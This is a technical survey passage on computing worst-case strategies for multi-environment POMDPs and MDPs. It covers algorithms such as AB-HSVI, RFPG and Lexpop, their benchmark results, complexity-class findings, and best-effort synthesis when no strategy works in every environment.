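Bovy and colleagues combine the set of POMDPs into one. Each state of the new model pairs an original state with a hidden, fixed environment label. In their bird example, three population levels and three experts give nine pairs, plus a few auxiliary states for the first step. There is no prior, so an adversary who knows the strategy chooses the starting probability of each label.

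A small problem adapted from Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, shows how to compute the best response to this adversary. The agent takes one of four actions, once:

| Action | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The adversary looks for the starting belief that makes the best action's average reward as low as possible. The minimum is 0.75, at even odds, where c and d are equally good. Finding this belief is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. A second linear program computes the agent's strategy, which is to toss a coin to choose between c and d. This strategy earns 0.75 on average in both environments.

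Solving each environment separately would not find this strategy. The best actions for the individual environments are b and a, and tossing a coin between them guarantees only 0.5.

In longer problems, each row of the table stands for a complete strategy. The exact algorithm by Bovy and colleagues builds these rows backwards from the last step, combining each action with a shorter strategy for each observation. With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts before its first observation has 2 strategies for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and about 2.1 billion for five. The algorithm can delete any row that another row matches or beats in every column, but the list still grows quickly.

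For long runs, their algorithm, AB-HSVI, approximates the value instead, using a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward loses 5% of its value for each step of delay. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best average reward from each belief. It repeatedly explores possible runs, choosing actions that look best under the upper bound and observations that lead to beliefs where the bounds are far apart. Each exploration tightens the bounds along its path. A linear program then finds the starting belief where the lower bound is lowest, and the next exploration starts there. The algorithm stops when the two bounds at this belief are close enough.

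The algorithm produces a strategy with a proved minimum reward and a proved limit on how much better any other strategy could be. Both bounds hold even if it runs out of time. In a version of the bird problem with five population levels, three actions and three experts, the lower bound after an hour was 35.84 and the gap between the bounds was 6.77, so the best guaranteed reward lies between 35.84 and 42.61. With three population levels, the algorithm finished in 2,039 seconds.

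These were deliberately hard cases. Of 100 randomly generated bird problems with three levels in which the experts disagreed only about transitions and rewards, the algorithm solved 65 in under 30 seconds.

In RockSample, the test problem with good and bad rocks, running time depended heavily on the layout and the number of environments. On a 5 × 5 grid with two rocks, AB-HSVI took 331 seconds when the rocks were near the robot's starting position, but did not finish within an hour when they were far away. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, finding a single strategy for all the environments took about twice as long as solving each one separately when there were two environments, 18 times as long for three, and 65 times as long for four.

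### Exact results for a few steps

Brice and colleagues compute the exact guaranteed reward for a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm starts from the first observation and follows only histories that can occur, updating one belief per environment. For each history, it calls itself with one fewer step and gets a list of achievable results. Each result contains one expected reward per environment, whereas a row in Bovy and colleagues' method needs an entry for every hidden state. The algorithm combines these results for each action and deletes any that another result matches or beats in every environment. For example, it would delete a result of (0.5, 0.5) from the table above because c is better in both environments.

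They also prove that with n environments, the agent never has to choose at random among more than n deterministic strategies. In the example with four actions, two were enough.

They tested the algorithm on RockSample, on robot navigation in buildings, and on a problem in which an aircraft may be a friend or a foe. Each run had an hour and 16 GB of memory. The table compares times in seconds with those of the earlier tool by Bovy and colleagues, which they set to allow no error:

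| Problem | States | Environments | Steps | New algorithm | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 × 3 grid, seven rocks | 574 | 35 | 3 | 2.2 | 2,129 |
| RockSample, 3 × 3 grid, seven rocks | 574 | 35 | 5 | 784 | over time |
| Robot navigation | 48 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 304 |
| Robot navigation | 48 | 2 | 6 | 914 | over time |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, two rocks | 30 | 2 | 7 | 164 | 25 |

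The new algorithm was faster on almost every problem. The earlier tool took on average 14,537 times as long on the runs it finished, but a few very short problems dominate this average. On one problem with a single step, the new algorithm took 0.0016 seconds and the earlier tool took 1,029 seconds.

The number of steps is the main obstacle. On the RockSample problem with 574 states, each additional step multiplied the running time by about 19. No test went beyond seven steps, and at that rate ten steps would take around 60 years.

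The earlier tool does much better if the designer accepts a small error. In one aircraft problem with six steps, where the final rewards range from −100 to 20, it finished in 1,212 seconds with an allowed error of about 0.005. The new algorithm did not finish this problem within an hour.

### Improving a strategy where it does worst

A designer who needs longer runs or thousands of environments can fix the size of the strategy's memory and improve the strategy step by step. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* does this with an algorithm called RFPG, which repeats two operations:

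1. Find the environment in which the current strategy does worst.
2. Adjust the strategy's probabilities in the direction that raises its reward in that environment fastest. This is called a gradient step.

Suppose a robot can take a left or a right route to its charger, and a rock lies in one of three places, each giving a different environment. The only number to choose is p, the probability of going left. The robot reaches the charger with probability 1 − p in environment 1, 0.2 + 0.8p in environment 2 and 0.9 − 0.3p in environment 3. Each gradient step changes p by 0.4 times the slope of the formula for the worst environment. The slope is −1 in environment 1 and 0.8 in environment 2.

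| Round | p | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Worst | Next p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.1 + 0.32 = 0.42 |

At p = 0.42, the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.58, 0.54 and 0.77 in the three environments, so the guarantee rises from 0.10 to 0.54. The best possible guarantee is 5/9, or about 0.56, at p = 4/9.

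However, a step can also lower the guarantee. The second step improved the strategy in environment 1 but made it so much worse in environment 2 that the guarantee fell from 0.50 to 0.28. Another step of the same size from p = 0.42 would also overshoot. RFPG therefore returns the best strategy it has found, which may not be the last. In this example, the loop never has to train on environment 3, because the strategy always does worse in one of the other two.

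For each memory state and observation, RFPG adjusts the probabilities of the possible actions and next memory states, so it optimises both how the agent acts and what it remembers. It takes ten gradient steps before searching for the worst environment again.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that crosses a small grid while the wind pushes it south. An obstacle is in one of three places, and each visit to it lowers the reward by 100. Three strategies, each made for a single obstacle position, had worst-case rewards of −105, −220 and −970. RFPG found a strategy with two memory states and a worst-case reward of −2.

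### Checking thousands of environments together

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* groups environments that respond in the same way to an action in a given state. This lets it find the worst environment for a strategy without evaluating the strategy in each one, which matters because the largest test problem has about 131,000 environments.

If a rock may be in any of 100 cells in a grid, there are 100 possible environments. When a robot moves to a cell, it matters only whether the rock is there, so the environments form two groups for that move. Once the strategy is fixed, a single model can describe all the environments, and the only choice left in it is which group applies at each move.

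An algorithm for ordinary MDPs can compute the worst result over these choices. This result may be too pessimistic, because the choices may contradict each other, for example by placing the rock in one cell at one step and in another cell later. But no actual environment can give a worse result. If the choices are consistent, they describe the worst actual environment.

If they are inconsistent, a verification program can split the set, for instance into rocks on the left and rocks on the right, and compute a bound for each part. If the strategy earns 5 in some environment on the left, and the bound guarantees at least 8 in every environment on the right, the program can discard the right-hand part without examining its environments individually. RFPG uses PAYNT, the tool also compared with SMPMC in the previous section, to search for the worst environment.

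PAYNT computes the value exactly, so the final strategy has a proved minimum reward over the whole set. Unlike AB-HSVI, RFPG gives no upper bound, so the designer does not learn whether a much better strategy exists.

RFPG was tested for an hour on each of six problems, which had between 81 and about 131,000 environments each. It was compared with SAYNT, a solver for single POMDPs, and with ordinary gradient ascent. Both were run on every environment separately, keeping the strategy with the best worst case, and on a single POMDP that combined the environments with equal probabilities. These methods could not handle the full sets, so they were given ten environments, and the resulting strategies were then evaluated on the full set.

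On the largest problem, where an electronic component has to serve requests before its battery runs out, the best of these strategies achieved 64% of RFPG's guaranteed reward. When RFPG was also given only ten environments, it achieved 91%. But on two of the three problems with the fewest environments, one of the simpler methods was 7% to 10% better than RFPG.

The choice of environment matters more as the set grows. Replacing the worst environment with a random one gave almost equally good results on a problem with 140 environments, but much worse and very unstable results on the one with 131,000.

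### Extracting a strategy from a neural network

RFPG computes its gradients over the complete state space, which becomes slow when a single environment has tens of thousands of states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system that instead trains a *recurrent* neural network on simulated runs. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. These numbers can take infinitely many values, so it is impractical to compute the network's expected reward exactly. Lexpop therefore builds a finite-state strategy that imitates the network, and PAYNT evaluates that strategy.

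The loop has four steps:

1. Train the network on the environments collected so far, starting with one chosen at random.
2. Extract a finite-state strategy from the network.
3. Use PAYNT to find the environment in which the extracted strategy does worst, and its exact reward there.
4. Add this environment to the collection and return to step 1.

RFPG trains only on the current worst environment, whereas Lexpop keeps the earlier ones in its training set.

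Hudák and colleagues tested two ways of extracting a strategy. The first, an existing algorithm called Alergia, records many runs of the network and arranges their histories in a tree. It then merges two histories if the network's behaviour after them is statistically indistinguishable. Each merged group becomes a memory state of the strategy. For example, if a robot acts the same way after one quiet step as after two, one memory state can represent both histories.

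The second method, called SIG, trains another network to copy the first one's actions. The new network's memory has a fixed number of states, such as three. During training, it may use a blend of these states, because gradient methods need small changes to have small effects, but it is gradually pushed towards using one state at a time. Lexpop then runs the new network on every combination of memory state and observation, and records the probabilities of each action and each next memory state in a table, which is the finite-state strategy.

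The table compares Lexpop with RFPG on seven problems, with ten runs of one hour each. It gives the worst-case result, averaged over the middle half of the runs. Higher numbers are better. The result for Drone is a probability of success, and the others are rewards.

| Problem | States | Environments | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 290.2 | 294.7 |
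| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −226 | −218 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174 | −161 | −163 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large version | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228 | −173 | −171 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −159 | −87 |

RFPG was better on the two problems with the fewest states, and Lexpop was far better on some of the largest. On Drone and Moving obstacles, the researchers had to limit RFPG to a single memory state because otherwise it could not complete its first round. The comparison shows Lexpop's advantage on large state spaces, but it left out the problem with 131,000 environments, so it does not show whether Lexpop is also better on the largest environment sets.

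The proved minimum applies only to the extracted strategy. The researchers estimated the network's reward from 512 simulated runs in the environments collected for training, so a designer who deployed the network itself would have no guarantee for the full set of environments.

The extracted strategy can also perform noticeably worse than the network. On the large version of Avoid, the gap grew as training continued. A copy whose memory could take continuous values matched the network's performance, which suggests the small number of memory states caused the gap. A larger memory might narrow the gap, but PAYNT would need more time to evaluate the strategy.

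## What a worst-case guarantee costs to compute

The algorithms in the last three sections solve some problems with hundreds of environments in seconds and fail on others with two dozen. Complexity classes explain part of this difference, but a problem's class depends on how its input is represented.

| Question | Input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can a strategy meet an LTL goal whatever the environment does? | Formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
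| Can an agent that sees the state of a game force it into a target state? | List of states | P-complete |
| Can an agent that sees only part of the state do so? | List of states | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can one strategy meet an LTL goal in every environment of a deterministic set? | List of states | PSPACE-complete |
| The same | Compact description | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Can one strategy succeed almost surely, or limit-surely, in a multi-environment MDP? | List of states | PSPACE-complete; polynomial time for a fixed number of environments |
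| Is the worst-case value of a multi-environment MDP at least λ, within a tolerance ε? | List of states, probabilities in binary | In EXPSPACE, NP-hard |
| The same | List of states, probabilities in unary | In PSPACE, NP-hard |
| Is this value at least λ exactly? | List of states | Open whether any algorithm can decide it |
| Can one strategy guarantee a given reward over a fixed number of steps when the state is hidden? | List of states | PSPACE-complete |

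### What drives each cost

Synthesising a strategy from an LTL formula takes a lot of computation because an algorithm has to convert the formula twice. It first builds an automaton that may have several possible next states, then makes it deterministic. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute the doubly exponential time to the second conversion. If each conversion turned a size of n into 2ⁿ, a formula of length 5 would produce an automaton with 32 states and then one with about 4.3 billion.

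A game whose graph is already listed needs no conversion. If the agent sees the full state, the algorithm works backwards from the target and adds each winning state once, so a game with 20 states takes at most 20 additions. If the agent sees only part of the state, the algorithm must work with sets of possible states, and 20 states form 1,048,575 non-empty sets.

Doyen (2024), in *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular*, reports that this second problem is EXPTIME-complete for both sure and almost-sure success, though an agent may be able to succeed almost surely but not surely. For example, suppose an opponent secretly chooses heads or tails and the agent guesses, repeating until a guess is right. No fixed rule is sure to win, because the opponent might always choose the other side, but guessing at random wins with probability 1. In such games, it is undecidable whether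 the agent can succeed with at least a given probability below 1, and also whether it can achieve an "eventually always" goal with probability 1.

Multi-environment MDPs are easier than general POMDPs because the hidden part never changes. According to van der Vegt and colleagues, deciding whether an agent can almost surely reach a target is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs but PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs. With 1,000 states and k environments, there are at most 1,000 × 2ᵏ pairs of a state and a knowledge set, so each added environment doubles the maximum. It is 8,000 for 3 environments and about a billion for 20. If the number of environments is fixed, 2ᵏ is a constant, and the time is polynomial in the number of states.

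For deterministic environments, the search needs to hold only one state of the product in memory at a time, so polynomial memory is enough when the input lists the environments. But a compact description can define far more environments than it has symbols. If 20 yes-or-no facts about the starting situation are unknown, there are about a million environments, so a single state of the product has about a million components. The goal affects complexity less, since De Giacomo and colleagues show that LTL goals stay in the same complexity class as the simpler goal of reaching a certain state.

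For approximate values, the complexity also depends on how the designer writes the probabilities. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 digits in binary but a million strokes in a unary tally. Complexity is measured relative to input length, so the same running time counts as lower complexity when the input is in unary. Precise probabilities require a lot of computation because an agent needs many trials to detect a small difference between environments. By the formula for distinguishing transitions, a difference of 2⁻²⁰ requires about ten trillion trials for an error of at most 1%, and each additional binary digit quadruples this number.

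Limiting the number of environments doesn't remove this difficulty, because Raskin reports that approximating the value is NP-hard even with two. Researchers have not determined how far the true complexity lies above NP. The exact question is open for both a given prior and the worst case.

### The dispute over hidden information

Kupferman and Vardi concluded that incomplete information does not raise the complexity of synthesis for goals in CTL, a logic for statements about possible futures, or in CTL*, which contains both CTL and LTL. The problem is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, whether or not the agent sees all the inputs.

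Chatterjee and colleagues replied in their 2007 paper on games with imperfect information that this result depends on writing the specification compactly as a formula. If the input is an explicit game graph, hiding part of the state raises the complexity of reaching a target from P-complete to EXPTIME-complete.

Both results are correct because they measure complexity against different inputs. For an LTL formula, the algorithm has to make an automaton deterministic even if the agent sees everything. If some inputs are hidden, the same conversion can also handle them, as in the projection method for LTLf. For a game graph, the algorithm doesn't need this conversion when the agent sees the state. If the agent can't fully see the state, the algorithm has to track sets of possible states, which adds an exponential blow-up.

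A short formula can also describe a very large game, so the problem takes a lot of computation relative to the formula's length even when the agent sees everything.

A designer who removes a sensor should expect the problem to become much harder in the worst case if it is given as a list of 1,000 states. If it is given as an LTL formula, the worst-case class is the same with or without the sensor. Removing the sensor can still change how long a particular problem takes, because the class only limits how fast the time can grow as problems get larger.

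### How environments can encode a logic puzzle

The proof that multi-environment MDPs are PSPACE-hard shows where their difficulty comes from. It starts with quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about variables that each take the value true or false. For example, "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. Swapping the quantifiers to "there is a y such that for every x ..." makes it false, because no single y is the opposite of both values of x. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

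The parts joined by "and" are called clauses. Van der Vegt and colleagues convert the formula into a multi-environment MDP with one environment for each clause:

1. The run goes through the variables in the order of the formula.
2. At a "there is" variable, the agent chooses true or false.
3. At a "for every" variable, a fair coin chooses.
4. In the environment for a given clause, the run moves to the target as soon as one of these values satisfies the clause. If none does, the run ends in a dead end after the last variable.

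In the example, the coin first sets x. If x is true, the first clause holds, so the agent reaches the target in environment 1. In environment 2, the run continues and the agent must make y false. If x is false, the agent reaches the target in environment 2 and must make y true in environment 1. The strategy "make y the opposite of x" therefore succeeds in both environments.

In a longer formula, several clauses may still be unsatisfied when the agent has to choose. The agent then knows that the environment belongs to one of these clauses, but not which, so its choices have to satisfy them all. Every sequence of coin tosses has positive probability, so a strategy that succeeds almost surely must also work for every sequence. Such a strategy exists exactly when the formula is true.

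The smallest unsolvable case is the formula "there is a y such that (y) and (not y)". One environment requires y to be true, the other requires it to be false, and the agent has no information about which one it is in.

The conversion produces a small model. Each variable needs three states, and the target and the dead end add two more, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a model with 302 states and 400 environments. A fast algorithm for every multi-environment MDP would therefore decide every such formula quickly.

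The model has no loops, and each run ends within about two steps per variable. The agent doesn't need to gather statistics, and the exact probabilities don't matter. The hardness comes from the number of environments, so it disappears when that number is fixed. Raskin points out that the proof also covers limit-sure success, because the two guarantees coincide when there are no loops.

### Limiting the number of steps

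When the state is hidden and runs have no time limit, the problem is undecidable. With a fixed number of steps it becomes PSPACE-complete, as Brice and colleagues proved for any number of environments. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, asked which further restrictions make it easier. They started with types of model that are easier when there is only one environment:

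| What the agent observes | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, with no chance in the transitions or observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state at some steps and nothing at others, with a probability that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state, with no restrictions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

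When an agent observes nothing, the problem stays in NP because the agent's strategies are short. Without randomness, a strategy for ten steps is a list of ten actions. An agent that receives one of two observations before each action may need a separate choice for each of 2,046 observation histories over the same ten steps.

With three environments, the blind agent needs to choose at random among at most three lists. An NP algorithm can guess the three lists and then use a linear program to check whether some mixture of them guarantees the required reward. Deterministic problems are also in NP, similarly because their best strategies fit into small trees.

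This argument needs more than a short strategy for each single environment. Suppose someone draws one of the environments at random and doesn't tell the agent which. If all the environments are blind, the result is a larger blind problem, and a list of actions is still enough. If the agent sees the state in all of them, the draw is still hidden, so the result is not an ordinary MDP and the best strategy may depend on the whole history. This is why the complexity in the first row of the table goes from P to PSPACE-complete.

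The problem can become this hard even if the environments differ only in the labels the agent sees. Suppose each state displays a different number. An agent that knows the numbering always knows the state. If several numberings are possible, the same number may stand for different states. Bovy and colleagues show that this can make the problem as hard as if the state were hidden.

In one known case, a set of environments is no harder to solve than its worst member. Suppose a robot's camera shows the exact state at some steps and nothing at others, and three environments differ only in whether the camera works 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. If the chance of a picture doesn't depend on the state, more frequent pictures can't lower the best expected reward. The designer can then compute a strategy for the 50% camera and ignore the other two environments.

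### Limiting the memory

Restricting the agent's memory usually makes synthesis easier. In a single environment, an agent that remembers only the current step number has an optimal strategy that uses no randomness, so an NP algorithm can guess one action for each step and observation and check the result.

With several environments, the agent may need to act at random, and without memory it can't coordinate its random choices. Suppose an agent with no sensor presses a button twice, choosing left or right each time. Environment 1 gives a reward of 1 if both presses are left, environment 2 if the first press is right, and environment 3 if the second press is right. An agent with two memory states can toss a coin once to choose a button and press that button both times, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2.

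An agent that must toss a new coin for each press does best by pressing left with the same probability p both times. It earns p² in environment 1 and 1 − p in the other two. These are equal at p ≈ 0.618, so the guaranteed reward falls to about 0.382. The exact value of p is (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational, so an algorithm cannot simply guess its digits and check them.

Such problems belong to the class ∃ℝ, the *existential theory of the reals*, which includes deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class lies between NP and PSPACE. Bovy and colleagues prove that finding a strategy that uses only the current observation and the step number is ∃ℝ-complete when the same strategy must work in several environments. For a single environment, the problem is at most NP-complete.

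For blind agents, the problem drops back to NP if the agent has at least as many memory states as there are environments, because it can then pick one of the lists of actions at the start and remember which. If the number of memory states is only required to be at least 90% of the number of environments, or any other fixed share below 100%, the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete.

This threshold does not apply to agents that receive observations, because they may need all their memory to store what they have seen. It is an open question whether some larger amount of memory would put the problem in NP for them too.

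### Ways to lower the cost

Removing environments reduces the maximum number of pairs. With 1,000 states, going from 20 environments to 10 reduces it from about a billion to about a million. The strategy then has no guarantee in the removed environments, unless they were redundant. For almost-sure success, a removed environment is redundant if a remaining one has the same possible transitions.

Narrowing down the environment early also reduces the computation. If a test at the start divides 20 environments into four groups of five, only 4 × 31 = 124 knowledge sets can occur after it. With 1,000 states, that makes 124,000 pairs of state and knowledge set. The test takes time, may require another sensor, and must be safe in all 20 environments.

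However, more observations do not always reduce the work. In the test problem Exponential, the observations produce the many knowledge sets that a winning strategy has to distinguish.

When the state is hidden, limiting the horizon to a finite number of steps makes an undecidable problem decidable, but the guarantee ends with the last step. This matters less if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the first 100 steps can make up at most 0.6% of the maximum total. But the exact algorithm by Brice and colleagues handled at most seven steps, which account for only about 30% of that maximum.

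An approximation algorithm need not give a definite answer when the true value is close to the threshold. For multi-environment MDPs without a time limit, an algorithm is known for the approximate problem but not for the exact one. For the finite-horizon problem with a hidden state, Brice and colleagues prove that approximation is PSPACE-complete too. Their proof uses a tolerance that shrinks as the problem grows, to about one in a million for a formula with 40 variables. It therefore doesn't establish how hard the problem is when the allowed error is fixed at 1%.

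Searching only for strategies without memory also reduces the computation needed. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that deciding whether such a strategy succeeds almost surely in a multi-environment MDP is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an algorithm can guess a strategy and check it in each environment separately. If no memoryless strategy succeeds, one with memory still might.

### Hard classes and easy problems

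A hardness proof shows that an algorithm fast on every input could also be used to solve a whole class of other difficult problems quickly. For PSPACE-hard problems, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and PSPACE differ, as researchers generally believe. For EXPTIME-hard problems, no such assumption is necessary, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. Neither kind of proof shows how common the hard inputs are, or whether a designer's own problem is one of them.

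The number of reachable pairs may be far below the maximum. In the version with 152 states and 39 environments, Grid, the hidden-hole problem, allows about 84 trillion pairs. PaGE, the tool by van der Vegt and colleagues, solved this version with a game of about 9,000 states. The robot senses the hole only from a neighbouring cell, so each observation concerns a few nearby positions, and most combinations of possible hole positions never occur.

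A small change to a problem can also greatly affect how hard it is for PaGE. PaGE failed on Exponential with 24 environments. If the agent is allowed one fewer guess, the problem becomes unsolvable, and PaGE proved this for 32 environments in under six minutes. These tests do not show typical performance either, because the researchers chose the problems, and Exponential comes from their proof that strategies may have to be large.

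## What to do when no strategy works in every environment

If no strategy works in every environment, a synthesis algorithm may return only the word "unrealizable". The designer then has to find out which environments conflict and decide what to change or settle for.

### Finding the conflict

For an environment E and an observation history h, let S(E, h) be the set of actions after which an agent that knew it was in E could still guarantee the goal. If two environments are still possible after h and their sets have no action in common, the agent's next action will lose the guarantee in at least one of them.

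In the two-doors example without the knock, the sets are {left} and {right}. If the agent can knock, both sets also contain "knock", and the designer has to check what the agent observes afterwards. If the knock sounds hollow in one room and dull in the other, the conflict is resolved. If it sounds the same in both rooms, knocking does no harm, but the agent faces the same conflict after every knock.

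Comparing environments two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose there are three actions, a, b and c, where a is fatal in environment 1, b in environment 2 and c in environment 3. Any two of these environments share a safe action, but no action is safe in all three.

### When exploring is irreversible

An action that separates the environments doesn't help if it makes success impossible in one of them. Suppose the agent cannot knock but can press a button. In the first room, the button lights a lamp. In the second, the lamp stays dark and the button bolts the safe door. The agent learns which room it is in by pressing the button, but in the second room it can then no longer use the safe door. If it doesn't press, it has to choose a door blindly, so no strategy can guarantee a success probability above 1/2. Collecting more data can't help, because a single press is enough to bolt the door.

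If the button bolts the door only 10% of the time, the risk may be worth taking. An agent that always presses succeeds with probability 1 in the first room and 0.9 in the second. It can slightly improve its worst-case chance of success by pressing with probability 10/11 and otherwise going straight through the right door, which gives it a 10/11 (about 0.91) probability of success in both rooms.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with proved regret bounds assume that every mistake is recoverable and essentially learn by trying everything.

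### Changing the problem

A new sensor removes a conflict if it lets the agent tell the conflicting environments apart before it has to commit. In the button example, a microphone that lets the agent knock and listen would be enough. A camera that measures the room would add cost and observation histories, but it would not remove the conflict if the rooms are the same size.

The designer can instead exclude an environment by assumption, but loses the guarantee if that environment is the actual one. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that computes an assumption under which an unachievable specification becomes achievable. If the assumption only forbids certain moves by the environment, the method can efficiently find one that forbids as few as possible. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions to assume is NP-hard, but finding a set from which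 no condition can be dropped is easier. With a method by Ehlers and Topcu, the system keeps its guarantee even when the assumption is violated, provided that at most k violations occur between sufficiently long periods without any.

Another option is to weaken the goal. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) studies strategies that must succeed only on input sequences for which some output sequence would succeed. Under this goal, the agent may fail in the room where both doors open onto a pit. The original conflict remains, because the other two rooms each have a safe door and the agent must still succeed in both.

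Randomising requires no new equipment or assumptions, but in the two-doors example the agent still ends up in the pit half the time.

### Best-effort strategies

Even when the designer cannot remove the conflict, some strategies are better than others. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) compares strategies by dominance. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. A *best-effort strategy* is one that no other strategy dominates.

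Suppose a robot has to leave a building that has a north gate and an east gate. A one-way corridor to the south leads to a dead end. Each gate is either open or locked for the whole run, and the robot can see whether a gate is open only when it reaches that gate.

| Strategy | Both gates open | Only north open | Only east open | Both locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go south | fails | fails | fails | fails |
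| Go north and stay there | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Go east and stay there | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Go north, then east if the north gate is locked | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

No strategy works when both gates are locked, so ordinary synthesis rejects all four strategies. But going north beats going south, because it succeeds if someone has left the north gate open. Trying both gates beats the other three, and it is a best-effort strategy because no strategy can succeed in the last column.

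If the robot could not turn back, it would have to choose one gate. Going north and going east would then both be best-effort strategies, since each succeeds in an environment where the other fails.

For a finite list of deterministic environments, a best-effort strategy always exists. Any strategy that succeeds in as many of the environments as possible is best-effort, because a strategy that beat it would succeed in more.

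### Judging a strategy one history at a time

Aminof and colleagues describe the environment set by a temporal formula. It may contain infinitely many environments, which can react to what the agent does, so an algorithm can't compare strategies environment by environment. It can use an equivalent test that sorts histories into three kinds:

- **Winning:** some strategy guarantees the goal from here. A best-effort strategy must guarantee it too.
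- **Pending:** no strategy guarantees the goal, but some strategy succeeds against at least one environment. A best-effort strategy must keep success possible.
- **Losing:** no strategy can succeed any more, so the agent may do anything.

Suppose a guard at each gate decides, when the robot arrives, whether to let it through. The robot starts in a pending history. Going south would make the history losing, so a best-effort strategy never goes south. If the north guard opens the gate, the history becomes winning and the robot must go through. If the guard refuses for good, the history is still pending, so the robot must try the east gate.

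A strategy that fails this test at some history is not best-effort, because replacing its behaviour from that history onwards gives a strategy that beats it.

Suppose σ passes the test but some strategy τ beats it. Then τ succeeds against an environment where σ fails, so the two strategies take different actions at some history h. This history must be pending, so some environment E lets σ succeed from h, and some environment F makes τ fail. In an environment that continues like E after σ's action and like F after τ's action, σ succeeds and τ fails, which contradicts the assumption that τ beats σ.

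This proof requires an environment set that contains such combinations, as a set described by a formula does. A list of environments may not contain them. Suppose a list contains three environments, and the agent acts once. Action a succeeds only in environment 1, and action b succeeds in environments 1 and 2. Both actions pass the test because they keep success possible, but b beats a. For a list, the designer therefore has to compare the sets of environments in which the strategies succeed.

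Repairs also show why a best-effort strategy exists for every goal and assumption. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) start with any strategy, find a history where it falls short, and repair it from there. They repeat this for the histories they have not yet settled. The resulting strategies approach a limit that does not fall short at any history.

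### Why best effort is no harder to compute

The algorithm by Aminof and colleagues solves three games on one graph, whose states track both the assumption and the goal:

1. Find the states from which the agent can guarantee "the assumption implies the goal", and a strategy f that does so.
2. Find the states from which the environment can guarantee the assumption, and forbid it to make moves that could leave them.
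3. In the restricted graph, find the states from which the agent and the environment could achieve the goal together, and a strategy g for the agent's part.

The agent follows f wherever f wins and g everywhere else.

Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. Building the graph from the formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case for both problems, and solving three games instead of one doesn't change the complexity class. Best-effort synthesis is also at least as hard as ordinary synthesis, because when a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so an algorithm for best effort also solves the ordinary problem.

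The restriction on the environment matters because the usual shortcut of replacing the goal with "the assumption implies the goal" fails here. Aminof and colleagues give the example of a captive droid that loads boxes onto a ship. Its captors will dismantle it if it stops while boxes are waiting. A best-effort strategy for the implication may load nothing at the first step, because this succeeds against captors who break their rule, even though the droid is certain to lose against captors who keep it.

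De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, tested three implementations on a game with a binary counter. The environment requests increments, the agent grants or ignores them, and the goal is to set every bit to 1. The assumption guarantees between one and ten requests in a row. An eight-bit counter that starts at zero needs 255 increments, so the agent can reach the goal only if the environment makes more requests than the assumption guarantees.

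With a limit of 1,000 seconds on a laptop, none of the implementations solved problems with more than eight bits. On the eight-bit problems, two of them ran out of time when the assumption guaranteed eight or more requests. The third solved all ten problems and was orders of magnitude faster. It translates the assumption and the goal separately, and uses one graph for all the games. The cooperative game, the main addition to ordinary synthesis, took less than 10% of its total time. On some problems it was faster than a tool for ordinary synthesis.

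The planning version by De Giacomo and colleagues describes the environment as a set of states and moves rather than as a formula. On a task where a robot must place one object while a person may interfere, it handled 1,000 locations, compared with six for the general method. With ten locations and up to six objects, finding a best-effort strategy took 10% to 15% longer than finding one that merely could succeed if the person cooperated.

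### What best effort promises

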